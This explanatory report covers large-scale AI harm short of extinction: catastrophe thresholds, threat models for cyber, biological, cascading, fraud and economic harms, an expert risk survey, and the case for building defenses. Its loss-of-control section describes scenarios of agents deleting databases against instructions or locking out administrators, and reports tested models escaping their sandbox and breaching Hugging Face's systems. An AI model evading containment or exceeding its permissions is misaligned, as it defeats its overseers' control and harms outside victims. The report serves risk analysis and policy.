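# Large-Scale AI Harm Short of Extinction: Foreseeing It and Building Defenses in Time

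## How much damage is meant, and how it is measured

Large-scale AI harm short of extinction is national or global damage that artificial intelligence causes, or helps someone cause, and from which humanity could in principle recover. Examples would include a long failure of a country's power grid, an engineered epidemic, or an economic shock that put a large share of a workforce out of a job within a few years. Many who study such harm think people can foresee the kinds of damage even when they cannot foresee the particular events. They disagree about whether anyone can build defenses before each new capability spreads.

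Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers sell access to a model but keep its weights private. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer cannot take it back.

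Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. An accident is harm that nobody intends, which happens when a system malfunctions or when it does what its operators told it to do with results they did not expect. Loss of control is a grave case in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it. Structural harm results from the combined effect of many ordinary uses of AI, without an attacker or a malfunction. It can occur, for instance, when thousands of firms each have good reasons to replace staff with AI and the labor market cannot absorb the people they let go.

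### Definitions and thresholds

CNAS (2024), a national-security think tank in Washington, observed that people discussing AI sometimes use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed sorting crises by how well a state can respond to them. Emergencies and disasters are at the lower end of this scale. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or badly managed. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. The same epidemic could therefore be a disaster in a rich, well-run country and a catastrophe in a poor one. That seems right for planning, but it makes events harder to compare. Most other definitions look at the damage itself.

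The US Congress took that second route in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It also required a government assessment of such risks, which researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, covers AI alongside asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

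Congress defined existential risk as the risk of extinction, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work started much of the academic research in this area, uses a broader definition. Willis and colleagues recount his scheme, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severely. The thinning of the ozone layer affected everyone but was endurable, while a genocide is terminal for its victims but local. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and for Bostrom they include any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails what humanity could become. A global tyranny that can never end is therefore existential by Bostrom's definition but only catastrophic by that of Congress. This report covers catastrophes short of extinction, which include a tyranny with some way out. A truly permanent one is something worse, though people living through the first years of a tyranny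 could hardly tell which kind it was.

The Act's definition contains no number, so Willis and colleagues took a threshold from a paper submitted to the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. That paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that causes more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage, and from which humanity can expect to recover. Willis and colleagues also used other measures because they thought this threshold was too narrow to use alone.

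California's legislators set a much lower threshold in SB 53, a frontier AI bill that became law in September 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In an earlier version, which a committee of the California State Assembly analyzed, the threshold was more than 100 people.

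The harm must also arise from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

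The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, covers "systemic risks". This is the Act's term for risks that come with the most capable models and could do significant harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The code does not measure these risks by a count of deaths or euros. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that loss of control is one of the code's concerns. It also grades losses of control by how severe and lasting they are. The mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of what the US government treats as a national-level event.

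| Definition | What it covers | Deaths | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | Events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide | No number | No number |
| Threshold from the UN paper, one of several measures in RAND's assessment (2024) | Global harm from which humanity can expect to recover | More than 10 million | More than $10 trillion |
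| California's SB 53 (2025) | A single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Systemic risks from the most capable models | No number | No number |

The two sets of thresholds differ by a factor of 200,000 in deaths and 10,000 in dollars. The crash of one full airliner would exceed California's threshold for deaths without setting back civilization. The gap makes sense because the UN paper's threshold is meant to classify world-historical events, while California's determines which risks a company must look for in advance and would be of little use for that if it started at ten million deaths. Under SB 53, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and every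 frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

California's SB 53 also defines which models count as frontier models, using computing power as a stand-in for capability. A frontier model is one whose training, including later modifications, used more than 10^26 operations. The legislators treated this definition as provisional. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and they told a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

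### What the numbers leave out

A threshold of this kind can include harms that hardly anyone lists as global catastrophes. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so both meet the UN paper's threshold every year. People evidently have something new and sudden in mind, but a definition built on that intuition would exclude damage that accumulates. This matters for AI because the RAND researchers suggest that its steady integration into critical infrastructure could lead to collapse by a long, slow process. They deliberately read the Act's definition broadly enough to include it.

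The single-incident rule in SB 53 has a similar gap. A thousand thefts of $2 million each, all with the help of the same model, would total twice the law's dollar threshold but would not meet it, because each theft is a separate incident. Mass unemployment would not meet it either, because it involves no specific incident and none of the conduct the law lists. Anyone who relied only on the two numerical tests would therefore miss most structural harm.

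Counts of deaths and dollars also leave out some of what people lose. Citizens can lose trust in their courts or elections without anyone dying. For this reason Willis and colleagues estimate deaths only to the nearest order of magnitude and also assess the disruption of ecosystems and of societies, including their economies and governments. This approach is less precise, because two analysts who agree that a death toll passed ten million may still disagree about whether a society became unstable.

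None of these measures covers likelihood, and a severe event may be improbable. Researchers can estimate both severity and likelihood for some hazards. The RAND team, for example, uses the geological record to put the annual chance of a volcanic supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or roughly one every 15,000 years. They give no such figure for an AI-enabled catastrophe. They call its likelihood deeply uncertain and dependent on human decisions about safety and use, and they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling from which to estimate it.

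### Real events on the scale

In June 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, wiping their computers. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, crashed Windows computers and kept them from restarting. Technicians had to repair the machines by hand while airlines and other businesses were at a standstill. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives the cost as more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

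A state's sabotage and a software vendor's mistake thus cost about the same. Both sums are above $1 billion, although neither event involved a frontier model, and it is unclear how much of the lost business a court would count as lost property. Both are far below the $10 trillion threshold, which would take nearly 800 CrowdStrike outages to reach.

COVID-19 did far more damage. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, and the International Monetary Fund projected lost output of close to $14 trillion through 2024. On those figures, it was a global catastrophe by either half of the UN paper's test. Governments reported about seven million COVID deaths, which is below the paper's threshold, so whether the pandemic meets the mortality half of the test depends on which count is used. According to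 Willis and colleagues, the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 also qualifies, as do several wars and famines. Catastrophes of this size are rare, but they have happened repeatedly, and civilization survived each of them.

In 2025, Brian Jackson and his RAND colleague David Frelinger estimated how much damage AI incidents could do by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. As Jackson summarizes their result, plausible damaging incidents would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. He adds that the largest would be significant for a whole country, but all would fall well below a national or global catastrophe. However, this method can only produce estimates as large as the damage that similar events have already caused. For comparison, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which reports on a survey of 272 experts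 who rated AI risks by likelihood and severity, describes mass harm that could kill millions.

Jackson thinks modest incidents can still matter because their damage adds up if they are frequent. He describes four futures that differ in how much of AI's benefit is lost to such damage. In the mildest, occasional local failures slightly reduce large gains. In the worst, damage spreads from firm to firm and across borders, and the total is nearly catastrophic even if no single event is. A country could therefore reach the upper part of the scale through many incidents that each fall in the lower part.

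### Why surviving matters

Recoverable harm is worth treating separately from extinction because people survive to learn from it. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians could repair the machines, executives could ask why one update had stopped so many of them, and customers could change suppliers. Jackson views today's minor AI failures in a similar way. People learn to use a new technology by experimenting, some experiments fail, and a run of minor failures could be a sign that people are learning. He adds that the amount of damage done along the way matters, and that it could become too much for a firm or even a country to bear.

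A survivable harm can leave a society less able to survive the next one. Willis and colleagues describe how the collapse of a civilization, by which they mean a fairly rapid loss of social and political order, usually with mass death and economic decline, could lead to extinction. The survivors might no longer be able to deflect an asteroid, or might have nuclear materials or pathogens without the institutions that kept these safe. Smaller shocks can also weaken a society. A government that has drawn on its reserves and its public's patience in one emergency has less of both for another, and overlapping crises can do more damage than the same crises would separately.

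No one can be sure beforehand which harms are recoverable. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have argued that humanity could rebuild after a collapse, but the RAND researchers judge that nobody understands the process well. Their table of countermeasures lists ways to improve response and recovery for each of the five hazards other than AI, such as food stockpiles for a nuclear war and faster development of medicines for a pandemic. They marked the entry for AI "not applicable" because they were too uncertain about how a catastrophe would unfold. Recovery is also uneven. Poor communities have fewer resources to prevent harm or to rebuild afterwards, and many people may never recover even if humanity as a whole does.

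How much a recoverable catastrophe matters compared with extinction is partly an ethical question. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, count everyone who might ever live, perhaps 80 trillion more people on one estimate that Willis and colleagues cite. By that count, extinction outweighs almost everything, and a lesser catastrophe matters mainly if it makes extinction more likely. Critics object that this sacrifices people alive today for people who may never exist, and those who base ethics on justice or on obligations to one's own community give more weight to harms that are probable and near. The two camps would divide a budget differently, but both have reason to prevent the lesser catastrophe, whether for the sake of the people in it or because of what might follow.

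To learn from a survivable harm, people need time to work out what went wrong, agree on a remedy and put it in place before something similar happens again. Jackson expects some accidents in complex, tightly connected systems whatever precautions people take, so the time between accidents matters at least as much as their size. If AI capabilities change faster than institutions can learn from the last incident, surviving it helps much less than it did with technologies that changed more slowly.

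## The kinds of damage expected, and how each would come about

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI capability would lead to a given harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides these accounts into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For example, the hazard might be a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The event would be an attack on a water company with the model's help, and the consequence would be a town without clean water. The hazard alone harms nobody, and the water company could use the same model to fix its software. Laying out the steps shows where people could intervene. The developer can restrict who uses the model, the company can keep intruders from accessing its pumps, and the town can have water tankers ready.

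How much harm AI has already done varies greatly by kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference drafted by researchers in Beijing with contributors from many countries, found substantial harm from crime and false information, increasing harm from failures in critical systems, and limited but accumulating harm to work and education. For catastrophic risks, it had to rely mainly on tests of models and expert opinion. The report also cites the OECD's monitor of press reports, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These counts rise when journalists take more interest in AI as well as when more goes wrong, so they are a poor measure of how fast harm is growing.

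### Attacks on power, water, hospitals and finance

To attack an essential service, an intruder first gets into its computer systems, for example through a software flaw or an employee who believes a false message. The intruder then moves to the machines that run the service and stops it by disabling them or locking out their owners. The people who depend on the service may not suffer until hours later, when batteries and stocks run out.

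AI can help most with the early steps of a cyberattack. It can search software for flaws, write malicious code and compose convincing messages in any quantity. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The experts were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

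The WannaCry attack, which did not involve AI, disrupted Britain's National Health Service for about a week. On May 12, 2017, a program that scrambles files and demands a ransom began to spread worldwide through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. Staff could not get into their computers, and some hospitals that had escaped infection switched off their own systems as a precaution. A security researcher found a way to stop the spread that evening, but recovery took much longer.

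Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. It reported that an estimated 19,000 or more appointments were canceled, and that emergency patients in five areas had to travel further for treatment. The government later put the cost at £92 million. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses that figure to suggest what is at stake if AI makes such attacks more frequent and severe. Most of the cost came from restoring and repairing computers afterwards, and only about a fifth came from care that patients missed during the week of the attack.

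A capable model would let an attacker improve on WannaCry in two ways. WannaCry exploited a flaw that already had a patch, so hospitals with up-to-date software were safe from it. A model that finds unknown flaws could give an attacker one that has no patch. Every copy of WannaCry also behaved the same way, so one researcher who found an off switch could stop it everywhere. An AI agent that adapts to each network it enters might have no such switch.

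AI adds much less at the later steps. How many patients come to harm depends on whether nurses can work from paper, whether the scanners are on a separate network, and whether the next hospital has beds. Recovery depends on clean backups and enough technicians. A hospital can prepare for all of this without knowing what tools the attacker will use, which is much of the appeal of resilience as a defense.

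WannaCry cost the health service about $120 million, roughly an eighth of California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. An attack on a regional power grid could do far more damage because hospitals, water pumps, phones and card payments all need electricity, and the cost grows with each day of a blackout. Malware can also break machinery that takes a long time to replace. Chin gives the example of Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which reportedly ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Backup generators, manual controls, spare parts and the ability to restart one part of a grid without the rest all limit this sort of damage.

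By late 2026, AI-assisted attacks had caused financial losses and disrupted many organizations, as the World Internet Conference report documents. Models had also carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defenders.

### Engineered disease

In a biological attack, as Chin describes it, a malicious person uses AI to help design, produce and release a disease agent. AI mainly contributes expertise. Language models can explain and advise, and specialized biological models can help with design, so people may need less training. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, and investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and a sophisticated laboratory. The worry is that AI will reduce how much of either an attacker needs. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but a contagious disease could reach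 people on other continents whom the attacker never considered.

Biological weapons could also do harm without an attack. Bales points out that if more states or groups kept them, there would be more places one could escape from, and even highly secure laboratories have had leaks.

Developers can withhold dangerous help, suppliers can check who is buying from them, and health services can detect an outbreak early and treat the sick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The report also says it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back. In April 2026 an international group of experts meeting in London warned that AI was lowering the level of skill required. The World Internet Conference researchers, who cite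 that warning, add that biological harm, unlike fraud, has not appeared in frequent incidents. Because a single incident could kill millions, that record is only mildly reassuring.

### Failures that spread between automated systems

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and then recovered, all within half an hour. In Chin's account of this "Flash Crash", one very large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs, which then reacted to one another. None of the programs had to malfunction. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". In a complicated and tightly connected system, small disturbances combine in ways nobody planned for, before anyone can step in.

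The same thing could happen wherever firms hand decisions to AI. They have good reason to, since the systems are cheap and fast, but over time the systems come to rely on one another's output. An error or outage in one can then set off reactions in the others before the operators notice. AI makes these reactions faster and more alike, because thousands of firms may build on the same model and share its mistakes. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for governments, found that only a few companies supply the specialized chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. An interruption at one of them could hit many banks at once.

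Bales argues that AI could err less often than the people it replaces and still cause more harm, if each error brings down a whole network where a human mistake would have affected one office. Firms may also choose a system that errs more often because it is cheaper, particularly if someone else pays for the accidents.

In 2010 a five-second automatic halt in futures trading was enough to steady prices. Hospitals and power companies cannot stop all their operations and restart, so they depend on keeping systems separate and on employees who still know how to do the work by hand. The best-known large failures of this type so far, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, have involved conventional software, but they give a fair idea of how a faulty update to a widely used AI model might spread.

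### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to end because the AI system goes on acting. Official definitions differ a good deal. The EU's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which read literally could cover a model that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to sort this out in a 2025 playbook. They went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one official definition, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They ranked those 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), then divided the scale into three degrees.

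| Degree | What happens | Where it lies on the scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage | An agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until they take it offline |
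| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The researchers adjusted that threshold for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four ended in extinction. None was a deviation, so they do not treat deviations as loss of control proper.

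The scale is crude. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both measures. The scale therefore gives a short disaster and a long one the same position if they cost the same amount. The bounded category is also very broad, ranging from a bad cyberattack to something just short of the end of civilization. Its main use is to separate failures that an organization can clean up alone from those that would require a government.

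A bounded loss of control would begin with an organization giving an AI system an important job, along with significant tools and permissions. The system would then malfunction or pursue something its operators did not intend, and do damage before they understood what was happening. Stopping it would mean shutting down something other people need. Stix and colleagues focus on the first step because nobody yet agrees which capabilities would make a system dangerous in this way. They advise giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and keeping AI out of some high-stakes settings.

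Several of those steps occurred together in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, which it described as an "end to end" attack by an autonomous AI agent, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted its models were responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In late August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published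 technical reports on the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic also disclosed cases in which errors in its test setup let models reach and affect outside systems.

On Apollo's scale, the Hugging Face intrusion was probably a deviation, since the victim contained it and nothing suggests damage close to $1.4 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control as it strictly defines the term. The July intrusion does not contradict that, because people regained control. But it does show models leaving an enclosure and entering another company's systems without anyone telling them to. The victim could not tell whether the intrusion came from a criminal, a state or a test.

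### Mass fraud and false information

A fraudster has to find a victim, tell a believable story and get paid. AI can produce the story with almost no effort from the fraudster, adapt it to each victim and tell it in a familiar voice. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and try to obtain money, sensitive information or access to accounts. Most individual losses are far smaller than a catastrophe, but the total could be large because a criminal who once had time for ten victims a day may now have time for many thousands.

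False political content spreads in a similar way, but it damages people's agreement about the facts. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video on social media showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform took it down after people reported it. According to Bales, such content may lead people to believe false things or to stop trusting accurate sources. The second could do more lasting damage because corrections come from those same sources.

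Ordinary precautions help against fraud. Someone who gets an urgent call can ring back on a number they already have, and a bank can delay an unusual transfer. Protecting public debate is harder because, according to the World Internet Conference researchers, methods for detecting synthetic content or tracing its origin remain unreliable.

The evidence is also stronger for fraud than for political manipulation. AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common they are. In experiments, AI-written content can persuade people about as well as human writing, but its real-world use for manipulation was not yet widespread when the report came out in February. A year earlier, Bales thought disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results.

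### Economic shock and concentrated power

An economic shock would be a structural harm. If AI can do certain tasks more cheaply than employees, firms will hire fewer people or pay them less. But higher productivity can also raise demand for work that AI does not do, and new kinds of jobs may appear, as IT support did after the computer. Bales notes that even if these effects balance out in the end, there could be a period of high unemployment or falling wages while people learn new skills. The harm depends greatly on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how many kinds of work it affects, since a clerk who loses a job to AI can retrain for another office job unless AI is taking over that one too.

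A government can hardly limit this harm at its source, because customers are paying for the same ability that displaces workers. Chin concludes that most of the effort has to come later, in managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people can still meet their needs. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* showed no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for junior workers in exposed occupations, such as writing.

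If AI replaces labor, power could also become more concentrated, because more of a country's income would go to the owners of capital and less to people who live on wages. Advanced AI is concentrated chiefly in the United States and China, and a company or government that pulls ahead can use its wealth to stay ahead. Past dictators needed soldiers and informers, who could refuse orders or change sides. Surveillance and automated force could let a ruler govern with the cooperation of far fewer people.

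Competition law, independent courts and contested elections limit this process, as long as they are working before the concentration becomes extreme. Giving more people access to powerful AI might also help, but it conflicts with the precautions against engineered disease and cyberattacks, which call for keeping some capabilities away from most people. Open-weight models are an especially clear example of this conflict, because they weaken the leading companies' position but cannot be recalled once released.

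### How one harm makes another worse

Several of these harms would probably occur together. In the threat model that Bales calls a polycrisis, AI causes several different harms that interact, making the total damage much greater than what they would do separately. If a cyberattack alone would do 10 units of damage and an epidemic alone would do 100, then on this model the two together would do well over 110. Bales argues that the combined harm could end in existential catastrophe. The model is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion, since harms can also compound in a disaster from which people recover.

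Bales starts from fairly cautious assumptions: power remains with many governments and companies, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. The trouble comes from harms that weaken a society's ability to deal with its other problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state, and repeated emergencies exhaust it. False information makes it difficult to agree on what is wrong, let alone what to do about it. Wealthy people, who have the most influence over the response, can protect themselves privately, for example by going to another hospital if the public one closes, and may therefore see little reason to act.

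When the WannaCry ransomware hit British hospitals in May 2017, ambulances could take patients to hospitals whose computers still worked. If the same attack had come in January 2021, when COVID-19 had filled British hospitals, more patients would have died. Neighboring hospitals would have had few beds or staff to spare, and rumors about which hospitals were safe might have kept sick people at home.

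Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales gives the example of a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, which then prevents other accidents. He sets such cases aside, along with the benefits of AI for defense, because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. His paper is therefore good evidence that harms can compound, but it doesn't show how often they will. Its main practical lesson is that systems need spare capacity. A hospital system that runs at its limit in normal times can't cope with an epidemic or a cyberattack, let alone both.

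### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 272 experts in 37 countries, designed to put numbers on dangers like these. The researchers, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. It covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only those in his or her own field, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

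For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Substantial harm meant, for instance, up to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

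The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations take no additional measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. With business as usual, the average expert estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Mitigations lowered the expected harm from every risk, but the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, each at 12%, and power centralization and inequality with unemployment, each at 11%.

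| The five risks with the highest expected severity | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

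"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts evidently thought that modest measures could reduce this risk a lot, but power centralization much less. One of them wrote that the companies building AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, so centralization reinforces itself. Saeri and colleagues connect this to other researchers' argument that power is spread out today partly because states and firms need people's labor and consent. If AI reduced that need, strikes, consumer choice and even votes might have less influence.

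The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the main responsibility for addressing them. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. The researchers write on MIT's website about the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk.

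Comparing that with the risk of a dam failing requires knowing what counted as a catastrophe. An expert could have had in mind a loss of $100 billion and no deaths, which is about eight CrowdStrike outages and one hundredth of the UN paper's threshold. Axios, which described mass harm that could kill millions, was therefore describing the worst of several things an expert might have meant. The researchers had first set the line at $10 billion but raised it after a trial, because some of the risks already seemed to cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion, where the CrowdStrike outage would fall.

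The percentages are also judgments rather than measured frequencies. An engineer can estimate how often a dam of a given design fails from the record of past dams, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven skill at forecasting. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Other research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The closest comparison is with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but for a far worse event, one with 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report that their figures are within a factor of ten of those on public forecasting sites, which is a wide margin for numbers of this size.

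Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. If four experts say 10% and a fifth says 60%, the average is 20%, which none of them believes. Participants differed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

The 18 risks also should not be combined as if they were independent, and the researchers warn against doing so. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competitive dynamics is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would give a misleading probability of about 85% for at least one catastrophe in five years.

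The survey shows what a large group of specialists feared in late 2025, and that nearly all of them thought affordable precautions would reduce the danger. The two scenarios support that view only loosely, because each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but the order of the five highest risks means little because their scores are only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale.

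## The case for building defenses as AI improves

The experts in the MIT survey had to imagine for themselves what sensible precautions would be. Other writers have tried to spell them out. They argue that a dangerous AI capability is expensive when it first appears but soon becomes cheap, so governments can keep it from most people for a while but probably not for long. In the meantime, hospitals, water companies and health agencies can prepare, because they can see from the most capable models what capabilities criminals will have later.

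### Buying time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the view that governments must keep dangerous AI models out of most people's hands indefinitely. This policy is called nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons, and in practice it means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees with much of its advocates' reasoning. She accepts that AI is advancing quickly, that it could make it far easier to hack infrastructure or release a new disease, that somebody would try, and that no country can reliably stop them at present.

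Her objection depends on two trends. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second trend. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If prices kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to develop would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

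Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the moment. For example, a government that wants to limit how many companies can train such models only has to watch a small number of enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. That ability stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper, so a government that wants to contain it has to watch more people every year. Export controls might stop a rival from building a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, but they are useless against someone with eight chips at home.

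Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, a problem nuclear inspectors have never faced. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone who owned a large field, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Their work would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner points out that the danger remains even if restriction is hopeless, which is where some supporters of open-weight models end the argument. She proposes building defenses during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between seeing that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available. Even a buffer that is too short to finish the work is worth using. If the buffer lasts 18 months and a hospital network needs three years to replace its old computers, a network that starts immediately will be exposed to attackers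 with the new capability for 18 months, compared with three years if its managers wait for the first attack.

For computer security, Toner suggests a large program to teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks and help them change how they work. She also wants software companies to build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive products before attackers gain the same abilities, and governments to plan how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes checks on who buys key materials, vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

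Much of the work of building defenses needs no AI at all. Even if a model designs a vaccine in an afternoon, someone still has to manufacture and administer the doses. This limits how far defenders can rely on having the best model. Some people think that will keep them safe, because next year's model can beat any attack that this year's model helped to plan. Toner thinks this will work to some extent, in some cases.

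Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping a new model private for a time, so that open-weight equivalents appear only months or years later. She calls this nonproliferation and supports it, as long as nobody expects it to last forever. Researchers can make the buffer start earlier by forecasting better. For instance, some AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps toward a biological weapon. When Toner wrote in 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known pathogens. She thought this forecast was clear enough to conclude that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

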